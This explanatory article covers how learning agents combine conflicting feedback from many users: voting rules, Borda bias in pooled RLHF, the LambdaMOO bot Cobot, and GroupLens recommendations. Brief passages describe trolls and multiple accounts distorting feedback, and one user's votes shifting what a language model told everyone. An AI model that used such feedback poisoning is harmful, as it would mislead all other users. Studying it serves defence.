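# Agents that learned from whole communities of users with conflicting feedback

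## How one agent can learn from many people who disagree

Many computer programs learn from their users. A film recommender revises its suggestions as viewers rate films, and a chatbot's developers may train its next version on replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. When a program serves a whole community, its users want different things from it. Some change their minds, some form opposing groups, and a few try to wreck it. Its designers must decide how much, if at all, each person's reaction counts. This problem arose well before modern chatbots. In 2000, a character named Cobot was learning from the players of a text-based virtual world, and by 2026 companies were retraining coding assistants on users' live reactions.

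### From a reaction to a changed behaviour

In computer science, an agent is a program that chooses actions, such as telling a joke or suggesting a line of code. When someone reacts to an action, a learning procedure turns the reaction into a number, called the reward. It then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which the agent chooses what to do in a given situation, so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The policy is often a set of probabilities. For example, if an agent in a chat room fills half of the silences with a joke and people laugh, the update might raise that probability from 50% to 55%. If they complain, the probability falls. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this kind of trial and error.

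Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as a rating or a thumbs-up. Designers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as a long conversation, an accepted suggestion or an annoyed reply. They rely on implicit feedback because, as *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) notes, real users are often reluctant to give explicit feedback. But a long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or still hasn't got an answer. Even praise can mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real exchange in which a user praised a chatbot for replies that broke its safety rules.

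Developers of chat assistants usually add a step in which people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. The developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score well with the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Standard RLHF produces a pooled model, trained on everybody's feedback together. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth. Cobot's designers chose the alternative, a separate per-user model of what each person likes. Per-user models can resolve the conflict if the agent talks to people one at a time, since it can joke only with those who like jokes. In a shared room everyone hears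 the same joke, so the designers still need a rule for combining the estimates.

Systems also differ in when they learn. Some update during use, after each reaction, while others retrain periodically. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers release a model, collect records of its interactions, train on them and release the result. The experiments in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) stopped short of this cycle and trained models on a fixed log of user conversations, though the researchers expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps updating. When users disagree, learning during use is riskier than periodic retraining because a hostile group can distort the agent's behavior within hours. Periodic retraining gives developers time to inspect the data, though they may not do so.

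A chatbot can appear to have learned from a user when it has not. One that repeats an insult because a user asked it to has the same policy as before. One that stops joking when asked may do so only because the request is still in the conversation, which the model rereads before each reply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a model may improve while the feedback is in front of it but does not retain the improvement once the feedback is gone. A practical test is to open a new conversation from someone else's account and see whether the behaviour is still different. Even then, the cause may be a stored note that the system looks up, which an engineer can delete without changing the model.

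### Four sources of conflict

The simplest source of conflict is taste. One user likes jokes between tasks and another doesn't, and neither is mistaken. Tastes may also divide users into factions, whose members agree with each other and disagree with another group on many issues. When tastes are scattered, each user's wins and losses tend to even out over many decisions, but a faction that loses one decision is likely to lose the next.

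People also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated near-identical exchanges in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. One rater had given the same two-line greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. For the median rater, scores differed by at least 15 points in over half of their similar pairs, though the share was about a fifth when all raters' pairs were pooled. The researchers think many of these raters had no opinion to report, which is plausible for a greeting. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten participants repeated side-by-side comparisons of replies after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. Where the original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases, not far above the half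 expected by chance.

The remaining source is sabotage by trolls, who give false or hostile feedback on purpose, alone or with others. The damage can spread beyond their own conversations. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's votes could change what a model told everybody.

Different causes of disagreement can produce the same pooled log of feedback. For example, sixty likes and forty dislikes of an agent's jokes could come from ten people who reacted ten times each, six of whom always like jokes and four of whom never do. They could also come from ten people who each enjoy a joke on six days out of ten, or from a contented community with one troll who pressed "dislike" forty times. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affected the feedback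 but that the learning system never receives, such as who gave it, by what standard, or on which day of the week. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a million reactions in the same proportion would be just as ambiguous.

### Ten users and a joke

Suppose the designers do know which person gave each piece of feedback. Ten people share a chat room with an agent that can tell a joke or stay silent. Six mildly like its jokes (+1 each) and four strongly dislike them (−2 each). Silence counts as zero.

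Adding up the scores gives 6 − 8 = −2, so the agent stays silent. A majority vote goes six to four for jokes. The median, the middle value when the scores are in order, is +1, which also favours jokes. With a mixture of per-user policies, the agent picks a person at random each time and does what that person would like, so it jokes 60% of the time. Bridging favours what people who usually disagree with each other both approve of. If the six and the four usually disagree, the joke fails because the four reject it.

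Now an eleventh user arrives and presses "like" twenty times.

| Rule | Ten users | All twenty new likes counted | Eleventh user counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2: silent | +18: jokes | −1: silent |
| Majority | 6 to 4: jokes | 26 to 4: jokes | 7 to 4: jokes |
| Median | +1: jokes | +1: jokes | +1: jokes |
| Mixture | jokes 60% of the time | jokes 87% of the time | jokes 64% of the time |
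| Bridging | silent | silent | silent |

The sum is the only rule here that reflects how much the four dislike jokes, which also makes it the easiest to manipulate. A person can shift it by exaggerating as well as by repeating their feedback. If one of the original six had reported +4 instead of an honest +1, the total would have been +1 and the jokes would have gone ahead. Counting each person once and capping each person's influence prevents both kinds of manipulation. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a public database of human judgements, adopts the principle of "one voter, one unit force" so that its most active contributors cannot dominate the scores. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) modifies the median so that no single voter can move the result by more than a fixed amount. However, these protections can hide strong dislike. In the example, the median would stay at +1 even if the four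 rated jokes at −100.

Mixtures, traditionally called random dictatorship, have a similar weakness. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that nobody gains by misreporting under such a rule if preferences have a certain mathematical form. They also prove that the loss of total welfare has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when a small group cares intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The chat room is a mild example, because joking 60% of the time yields an average total of −1.2, which is worse than silence. In the data they examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems, the loss stayed limited because preferences did not follow that pattern.

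Bridging favors what people on opposing sides both approve of, which protects whichever side would otherwise lose. *Bridging Systems* (2023) gives the example of a feed of political posts that puts the post both parties like at the top and the most divisive one at the bottom. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the platform X, publishes a note only when people from opposing sides rate it helpful. Such a rule requires a way to tell which side people are on, and it gives either side a veto. Whether four people out of ten should be able to silence the jokes is a value judgment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that aggregation rules encode different normative priorities, and that predictive accuracy alone may not justify choosing one in high-stakes settings.

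### What voting theory adds

With only two options, a majority vote at least gives a clear answer. With three it may not. Let one user rank the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority goes round in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, when there are more than two options no procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

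- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- it always produces a ranking, never a circle;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
- no single person's preferences always prevail;
- the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Scores such as +1 and −2 carry more information, and a designer can avoid the theorem by summing them, but this assumes that one person's −2 counts twice as much as another person's +1. Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless. An agent that combines many people's feedback must therefore either violate one of the theorem's conditions or rely on these comparisons, and it is better for its designer to know which.

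Ordinary preference learning on pooled data violates the last condition. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure, given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, ranks options by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

Suppose the agent in the chat room can also make a light remark. The six rank the joke first, then the remark, then silence. The four rank the remark first, then silence, then the joke. The joke wins 60% of comparisons against each alternative, so it scores 0.6. The remark wins 40% against the joke and 100% against silence, an average of 0.7. Silence scores 0.2. The remark scores highest, although six in ten people prefer the joke to it. If silence is no longer an option, the joke wins, even though nobody's preferences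 have changed.

Many people would call the remark a good result. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrower, stronger support, and they mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. Borda works less well for a minority with a lot at stake when no compromise is available. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training removes the information, which slightly benefits the majority and seriously harms the students who needed it. A comparison records which reply a person preferred but not how strongly, so in the original choice between a joke and silence, the four strong dislikes count the same as four mild ones.

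The Borda count determines how the options rank, but not how often the agent uses each one. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model fitted to pooled comparisons behaves on average as if it picked a rater at random for each question and copied that rater's choice, provided that users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. Given a choice between jokes and silence, such a model picks jokes 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. But developers then train the policy for higher reward, and Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training magnifies small gaps. Under their formula, an agent that starts from even odds and trains at ten times the basic strength ends at odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the four people who prefer silence hear jokes 98% of the time.

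A designer who wants a true mixture has to record who gave each piece of feedback because, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) observes, different populations can produce identical comparison data. Suppose half of one community ranks a joke first, a remark second and silence third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second community, half ranks the remark first, the joke second and silence third, and the other half reverses that order. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both communities, so pooled comparisons can't reveal that the remark is nobody's favourite in the first but the favourite of half the people in the second.

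### Deciding whose feedback counts

Even if each account counts only once, the eleventh user can open nineteen more accounts and bring the sum back to +18. So most designers also use gating, which means deciding who can influence the system at all, with what feedback, and when. They may ignore new accounts, discard reactions on certain subjects, or score each user's reliability and exclude the users with the lowest scores.

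A filter meant to remove trolls can also remove sincere people who disagree with the majority. If it dropped everyone in the minority, it would remove the four people who dislike jokes, leaving only feedback from people who like them. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two sets of opinion data in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, 19 of 123 raters in one and 40 of 207 in the other. The filters often removed sincere raters who disagreed. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, far below the true share of spammers. When they removed more, the average opinion moved away from that of the honest raters. Most spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but the filters are often based on the assumption that spammers answer at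 random.

Filtering raters by consistency can also favor some views over others. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm judgements, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters tended to see more harm. It is still unclear whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

Knowing which group each rater belongs to helps. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate answer for each group, along with each rater's reliability. It was tested on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority. As the groups disagreed more, standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view, while the new model recovered most of it. The model still did worse for the minority than for the majority, mainly for lack of data. Each item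 had five ratings, so about three items in four would be expected to have at most one minority rating, and a single dissenting rating could as easily be spam.

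## Cobot: rewards and punishments from the players of a text world

Cobot had a separate model for each user and used it only while that person was in the room. Its designers relied on these models rather than trying to tell honest users from dishonest ones. In 2000, it was unusual for a program that learned from people by trial and error to deal with several users at once. Earlier ones, such as spoken dialogue systems, dealt with one person at a time.

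### LambdaMOO and its earlier robots

The room was in LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. LambdaMOO is a MUD, or multi-user dungeon, which Curtis defines in *Mudding* as a text-only virtual reality that many people share over a network and can extend themselves. Players typed commands to walk around a mansion, and everyone in the same room shared a chat channel. Players could also act on each other with verbs. If a player typed "comfort buster", everyone in the room read that the player had comforted Buster. Players wrote most of these verbs themselves, and the set changed from week to week.

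Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, next to the Linen Closet, where guests tended to appear. So people who had known each other for years shared the room with newcomers. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that the room usually held five to twenty people, and that an event, such as a remark or a hug, occurred every ten or eleven seconds. Players liked tinkering with programmed characters, which made LambdaMOO attractive for experiments, as the text adventure LIGHT later was for researchers at Meta.

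Text worlds had programmed characters for years before Cobot. The best known was Julia, the subject of Foner's case study *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (1993). Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Julia, which logged in over the network as a human player would. *A peek at Julia's implementation* (Foner, 1993) reproduces part of the code, which Julia shared with a simpler robot called Colin. The excerpt is a long list of hand-written patterns. For example, Julia gave one of a few evasive answers to any message that contained "are", "you" and "robot" in that order. Julia also stored a map and a record of the players, and could report who had been where a few minutes earlier. So it learned facts about its users, but its way of replying came from Mauldin's patterns, not from users' reactions.

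One of LambdaMOO's own robots, the Markov chainer, listened to a room's conversation and built a statistical model of it. It learned from everyone who spoke, but not from what they thought of its output. Another, the Cockatoo, was a virtual bird in the Living Room that sometimes repeated a remark it had overheard. Most of the commands players directed at it were attempts to gag it. These commands were a kind of feedback, and they suggest that the regulars would tolerate little noise from a machine.

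### Popular before it learned from feedback

Cobot arrived in September 1999 and at first did little except answer one or two questions about why it was there. About three in every thousand events in the room involved it. During this time it counted the verbs each player used and received, and the verbs each pair of players used on each other. After a month the designers let players ask about these figures. A player who typed "relate me to Buster" might learn that Buster ranked 14th among the player's companions, while the player ranked first among Buster's.

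Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2000), in an earlier paper also titled *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, report that interactions with Cobot then jumped to more than 50 per thousand events, over twice the figure for the next most popular character. Players discussed their rankings, sometimes with mock tears, and began to compete for them. Some tried to become the "most hugged" person in the room, and others tried to climb the list of Cobot's favourite playmates, which depended on how much they interacted with it. One player announced that they had worked hard to overtake HFh, the character of Charles Isbell, one of Cobot's designers.

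This competition later mattered for the learning system, which counted a hug as mild approval. The rankings continued throughout the trial, so a player who hugged Cobot to move up the list would have rewarded whatever it had done last, quite possibly without meaning to.

Before the trial, Cobot had also learned a little by imitation. If a player hugged it, it could look up how other people had responded to that player's hugs and respond the same way. It needed separate records for each player because the same verb meant different things from different people. "Zap", which gave someone a static shock, was a friendly greeting from some players and a sign of extreme displeasure from others.

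### Nine actions and two commands

Until May 2000 Cobot mostly spoke when spoken to. On 10 May the designers switched on a system that let it act unprompted and learn from the response. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions:

- say nothing;
- announce that it wanted to talk about sports, or about politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or the politics pages of the *Boston Globe* (four actions);
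- start a "roll call" from a noun, or from a verb phrase, that someone had just used (two actions);
- comment on the mood of the room, for instance that it was quiet;
- introduce two people who had never interacted in front of it.

Roll calls were a local word game. Somebody tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might announce a "tired of Lewinsky" roll call, and everyone who felt the same would join in.

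Any player could give Cobot explicit feedback by responding with the command "reward" or "punish", which gave it a positive or a negative number. Implicit feedback came from gestures that players already used on each other, such as hugging for approval and spanking for disapproval. The designers gave these gestures smaller numbers, which made sense because players often meant them as jokes. If someone responded several times to the same action, the numbers were added together.

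Cobot credited all of this feedback to its most recent unprompted action, until it took another one. Its learning algorithm also passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. This method was rough because Cobot was still answering questions and chatting, so a player might hug it for a funny reply and accidentally reward a roll call from two minutes earlier. The designers knew about such mistakes and treated them as noise.

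For each user, Cobot kept a set of numbers describing the situation, including how active the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were present, which kinds of verbs people had been using, which room Cobot was in, and whether anyone had recently done a roll call. Another number, the "bias", was always 1. Each number had nine weights, one for each action. A positive weight made the action more likely when the number was high, and a negative weight made it less likely. The bias weights therefore represented preferences that held in every situation, while the other weights could represent preferences that depended on the situation, such as liking roll calls only in a lively room.

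All weights started at zero, which made the nine actions equally likely. Cobot then adjusted the weights with a policy-gradient method to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Each user had a separate set of weights, and only that user's feedback changed them.

### Why not one model for everybody?

In *Cobot*, their conference paper on the trial, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues give three reasons for this separation. They thought it obvious that people's tastes differed, and saw no point in making the program discover this. A pooled model could have taken a list of who was present as part of its description of the room, but it would have had to learn that the list mattered.

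It would also have needed far more data than Cobot could get. About 250 people gave feedback, and any combination of them could be present, so the number of possible groups was enormous. Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month. Players would soon give up if their training had no visible effect, so Cobot had to learn something from very little feedback.

The remaining reason was fairness, since the designers expected a few people to train Cobot far more than others and didn't want those people's tastes to dominate. With separate models, six hundred rewards from one person only make Cobot's estimate of that person's preferences more certain.

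### One vote for each person present

When several people were in the room, Cobot chose its actions from a mixture of their policies. The Cobot papers print no formula for this and refer readers to Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Christian Shelton, one of Cobot's designers, argues there that someone who habitually gives rewards twice as large as another person's shouldn't get twice the control, so everyone present gets the same total vote. In situation *x*, the probability of action *a* is

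π(*x*, *a*) = Σ αₛ(*x*) vₛ(*x*, *a*) ÷ Σ αₛ(*x*)

where the sums run over the people *s* who are present. The term vₛ(*x*, *a*) is the share of a person's vote that goes to action *a*, and a person's shares add up to 1. The term αₛ(*x*) is how much of their influence the person spends on situation *x*. It adds up to 1 over all situations, so people can spend more where they care more, at the price of having less elsewhere. If everyone spends the same amount, the formula is a plain average.

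However, a user's vote can differ from their preference. Suppose there are two actions, and Ann wants only the first while Ben wants an even mixture. If Ann votes for the first, Ben can get the even mixture by voting entirely for the second. If Ann then leaves and the agent keeps Ben's old vote, it will choose the second action every time, which Ben never wanted.

Shelton's method therefore stores an estimate of the policy each person prefers and recalculates the votes for each group. It assumes that a person's average reward falls as the agent's policy moves away from the preferred one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Each person's best vote makes up the difference between what they want and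 what the others' votes would produce, as far as possible without using negative votes.

A simulated maze shows the benefit of the extra work. Two loops meet at a fork, and one user rewards the agent for completing the left loop while the other rewards it for completing the right. If the agent averages their ideal policies, it chooses its direction at random at every step along the upper corridor and moves back and forth near the fork. If it adds up their rewards, it can do no better than circle one loop forever, and the other user gets nothing. Under Shelton's method, both users use most of their influence at the fork. The agent picks a direction at random there and then completes the loop, so both users get a turn.

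Cobot probably needed this less than the agent in the maze did, since starting a roll call now doesn't stop it from introducing two people five minutes later. It is also unclear how much of Shelton's method Cobot used. Shelton tested the method only in simulation, with a short list of distinct situations, whereas Cobot's description of a room included continuous quantities such as the rate of conversation.

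### Five months of training

The published results cover 10 May to 10 October 2000. In that time Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, or about one every three and a half minutes. Of these, 3,171 (about 5%) drew at least one recorded reward or punishment.

The feedback came from 254 people, but a few gave far more than the rest, as the designers had feared. Of the 254, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 responded to 50 or more. One of the 15, whom the researchers call User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of all those that drew feedback.

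For the great majority of users, Cobot's final policy was close to its initial one, in which all nine actions were about equally likely. Most of them had given it too little feedback to learn from, and some may have had no consistent preference. The clearest results came from User M and another dedicated trainer, User S.

| | User M | User S | Untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the user responded to | 594 | 69 | none |
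| Total strength of the responses | 607.63 | 105.93 | none |
| Favourite | roll calls, probability 0.99 | comments on the room, probability 0.38 | none (each action 0.11) |
| Entropy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| Equally likely actions that would give this entropy | 1.0 | 6.9 | 9 |

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and with nine actions it can't exceed 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine. Cobot had two kinds of roll call, and dividing M's 0.99 probability of a roll call equally between them would have given an entropy of about 0.7. The entropy of M's policy was only 0.03, so the policy must have put nearly all of that probability on one kind.

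S's preference was milder. If Cobot had spread the other 62% evenly over the remaining eight actions, the entropy would have been 1.95, very close to the actual figure, so S apparently had one favourite action and little preference among the rest. S's feedback averaged about 1.5 points per action, compared with M's 1.0, so it must have included some repeated rewards or punishments. Under a mixture, this stronger feedback gave S no extra influence.

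To check these policies, Isbell and colleagues compared how M's rewards and M's learned policy ranked the nine actions, and found near-perfect agreement. Agreement was similarly strong for S. This agreement is good evidence that the algorithm worked, but only weak evidence that the users were pleased, because Cobot had learned the policies from those same rewards. They also compared Cobot's behaviour with M present and absent. It shifted strongly towards M's tastes when M was there and returned to a more even mix afterwards.

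Suppose M is in the room with nine people whose policies are still even. A plain average would raise the probability of a roll call from 22% to 30%. Shelton's full method would produce no shift, because it would treat the other nine as asking for variety, and they would outvote M. In a room of nine or more, a visible shift suggests either a plain average or a rule that left out people who had never given feedback. In smaller rooms, Shelton's method would also produce some shift toward M's preference, so the published results don't settle which rule Cobot used.

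A few users had tastes that depended on circumstances. The researchers found them by comparing the weights on each feature of the room with the same user's bias weights and looking for features whose weights pointed in a clearly different direction. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User B seemed more likely to ignore Cobot when many friends were around. User P followed Cobot to its "home" elsewhere in the mansion to train it in private, and appeared to want different things from it there than in the Living Room. A model with one fixed taste per person would have missed these differences. The effects were small and appeared in only a handful of people, and the researchers' explanations for them are partly guesswork.

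### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward per action fell over time, though it should rise if a reinforcement learning system is working. Isbell and colleagues argue that players weren't necessarily growing unhappy with Cobot, and they offer two other explanations. One is that players valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May might irritate them by August. The other is that satisfied players stop giving feedback once Cobot does what they expect. As evidence for the second explanation, they cite M and S, who both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

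The total amount of feedback, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell along with the average. This rules out the explanation that players were punishing Cobot more and more, since the total would then have held steady or risen. Annoyed players could still have silenced Cobot or left the room, and neither would have appeared in these figures.

Satisfaction is a plausible explanation for M and S, but it can't account for most of the other users. Cobot had learned almost nothing about the 218 people who gave it little feedback, so they can hardly have stopped because it had learned their tastes. More likely, the novelty of the commands wore off. Interactions had also risen sharply and then declined after the designers added Cobot's earlier features, although they settled at a higher level than before.

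Even for M and S, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The published chart seems to average over all of Cobot's actions, including those M and S weren't there to see, so it would show the same decline if they had simply visited less often. A better measure would be how often each of them responded to the actions they witnessed. It would have been better still to go back to an untrained policy for a week, which the researchers don't report doing. A satisfied user would presumably have started complaining, whereas a bored one wouldn't have bothered.

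A user who stops giving feedback may be content or may have given up complaining, and the two cases call for opposite responses. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, an action that earns no reward or punishment leaves the weights unchanged. If Cobot's variant worked this way, it would have kept favouring roll calls whenever M was present, whether M was content with them or sick of them but no longer inclined to type "punish". The researchers concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success, which seems right. But checking that policies match past feedback doesn't solve the problem either, since it can't detect a change in taste after the feedback stopped.

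### Spam, silence and the regulars

Before introducing Cobot, Isbell spent several months in LambdaMOO as an ordinary player, making friends and asking people what they thought of the idea. The designers also tested the learning system in a private room, mainly to find out how often Cobot could speak without annoying people. Cobot normally whispered its answers to whoever had asked, but some players still complained that the Living Room had become noisier, and others that Cobot had changed it for the worse. Some of the noise came from players who kept asking Cobot for rankings out loud.

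The designers responded with controls that worked separately from the learning system:

- Any player could silence Cobot. For a random length of time it would then whisper to individuals but say nothing to the room.
- Any player could opt out of its statistics. Cobot would still respond to that player but would leave the player out of its statistical models.
- Its owners and a group of chosen regulars could tell it to ignore a particular player. It would then stop interacting with that player, apart from an occasional reminder that it was ignoring them.

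LambdaMOO also had a general "gag" command, with which players could hide all text from an object on their own screens.

The power to have someone ignored was a form of gating based on social standing. Long-time members could restrict a newcomer, but a newcomer could not restrict them without joining the chosen group. Isbell and colleagues called these measures the minimum necessary, but they introduced them to control noise and describe no procedure for detecting or discarding dishonest feedback. This gap mattered less because each user had a separate model. A troll who punished every sensible action would spoil only the troll's own model, which had no effect once the troll left. While present, the troll would have one vote among many, but a person logged in as several characters would presumably have had several votes.

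### When a group wants something never to happen

The protection against heavy trainers also limits the influence of people who strongly object to something. Suppose ten people are in the room, and four of them dislike roll calls so much that they punish every one until their own policies give roll calls a probability of zero. The other six haven't trained Cobot. A plain average cuts the probability of a roll call from 22% to 13%, or from nearly four an hour to a little over two at Cobot's usual pace. If one of the six is instead User M, who likes roll calls, the probability goes back up to 21%, which almost cancels out the effect of the four opponents.

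Punishing Cobot further wouldn't help these users, because their own probability for roll calls is already zero. Roll calls would stop only if everyone present had rejected them completely. If a single guest who had never trained Cobot joined ten users who had rejected roll calls, they would resume at a rate of about one every three hours.

Shelton's more elaborate method has the same limit, because it doesn't allow negative votes and its reward estimate can't represent a strong aversion. The estimate counts a loss when the agent spends less time on things a person likes, but ignores what the agent does instead. The formula therefore treats someone who finds roll calls unbearable the same as someone who merely gets nothing out of them, provided they like the same other actions equally.

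So the opponents would have had to use commands outside the learning system. Any one of them could silence Cobot, but that stopped everything it said aloud, including the things the other six enjoyed. A player could instead gag Cobot, which hid all its remarks from that player alone. The opponents needed a way to block one action and keep the other eight, but Cobot had no command for that.

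## GroupLens and MovieLens: recommendations built from other people's ratings

GroupLens, which researchers at MIT and the University of Minnesota built in the early 1990s, used some people's ratings to predict what others would like. Cobot never used one person's feedback to guess another's taste, so it learned almost nothing about most of its users. GroupLens also avoided Cobot's hardest problem, which was that everyone in the Living Room had to read the same roll call. It advised each user separately, so two factions could get opposite advice.

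GroupLens recommended articles on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards called newsgroups, which numbered more than 8,000 by 1994. Users could rate an article from 1 to 5, usually with one keystroke. The system predicted how much other users would like it, and their news-reading programs showed the prediction next to the title. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) based these predictions on the assumption that readers who have agreed before are likely to agree again. Computer scientists call this method collaborative filtering.

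### How the prediction works

A common version of the formula predicts the rating that user *u* would give to item *i*:

p(*u*, *i*) = r̄(*u*) + Σ w(*u*, *v*) × [r(*v*, *i*) − r̄(*v*)] ÷ Σ |w(*u*, *v*)|

The sums run over *u*'s neighbours, the people *v* who have rated the item and whose past ratings are most like *u*'s. r(*v*, *i*) is a neighbour's rating of the item, and r̄ is a person's average rating. The weight w(*u*, *v*) is the correlation between *u*'s and *v*'s ratings of the items both have rated. It is +1 if their ratings rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposed.

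Mean-centring subtracts each neighbour's average rating from their individual ratings, which corrects for generous and harsh raters. A 3 from someone who averages 2 then counts the same as a 5 from someone who averages 4.

Suppose Dana and Eli like horror films, Fay and Gus like romances, and Hana is new.

| | Horror 1 | Horror 2 | Romance 1 | Romance 2 | Average of all ratings | New film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
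| Dana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eli | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fay | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gus | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hana | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | ? |

Hana's ratings correlate at 0.95 with Dana's and at 1 with Eli's. Dana rated the new film 2 points above their own average, and Eli rated it 1 point above theirs. The prediction for Hana is therefore 3 + (0.95 × 2 + 1 × 1) ÷ (0.95 + 1), or about 4.5. Ivo, another newcomer, rated the same four films 2, 2, 4 and 4. Ivo's neighbours would be Fay and Gus, and the prediction would be 2. A plain average would give 3.25 for both Hana and Ivo.

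The size of the factions doesn't affect Hana's prediction. If forty more romance fans joined and rated the new film 1, the plain average would fall to 1.2, but her prediction would still be 4.5. A minority therefore keeps its own recommendations, as long as enough of its members rate things.

Resnick and colleagues also gave negative weights to people who disagree with the user. In their version, Fay's and Gus's dislike would count in the film's favour for Hana, and the prediction would be 4.2. Lam and Riedl (2004) left out negative weights in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* because, in their experience, these often produced recommendations that didn't suit the user.

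### Testing it on Usenet

In a public trial that began in February 1996, 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings over seven weeks. *GroupLens: Applying Collaborative Filtering to Usenet News* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) compared the personalised predictions with a plain average of everyone's ratings. The table shows how closely each correlated with users' actual ratings.

| Newsgroup | Everyone's average | Personalised prediction |
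|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Recipes | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Linux development | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The average rating was almost useless for predicting how a user would rate a recipe. Konstan and colleagues suggest that many pairs of users shared only some tastes, such as a vegetarian and a meat-eater who both like chocolate desserts. Users agreed more about jokes, but largely because the newsgroup received many articles that weren't meant to be funny. Personalised predictions helped even for jokes, though for recipes their correlation with users' ratings was still a modest 0.33.

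The researchers also tried measuring similarity across all newsgroups at once, and the predictions got worse. Two people who laugh at the same jokes may not like the same food, so a user can belong to different factions on different subjects. Resnick and colleagues had worried in 1994 that readers would split into isolated "tribes", but hoped that people who belonged to several groups would carry the best ideas between them. The trial makes such overlaps plausible, but it didn't measure whether good articles passed between groups.

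A bigger practical problem was the shortage of ratings. In busy newsgroups some users rated only 1% or 2% of the articles, and more than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks. Reading time, a form of implicit feedback, gave predictions nearly as accurate as those from explicit ratings. But neither kind of feedback helps with an article that nobody has opened yet. Resnick and colleagues also noticed that if the first few readers rate an article too highly, others will read it and correct the score, but if they rate it too low, the people who would have liked it may never see it.

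### Filterbots

To get more ratings, the researchers added filterbots, programs that rate every item by a fixed or learned rule. In *Using Filtering Agents to Improve Prediction Quality in GroupLens Research Collaborative Filtering*, Sarwar, Konstan and colleagues (1998) found that even a spell-checking bot could make the system more useful where ratings were scarce. GroupLens treated a filterbot like any other user. If a reader's ratings correlated with the spelling bot's, the bot became one of that reader's neighbours. For a reader who didn't mind typos, the correlation would be low and the bot would have little or no influence.

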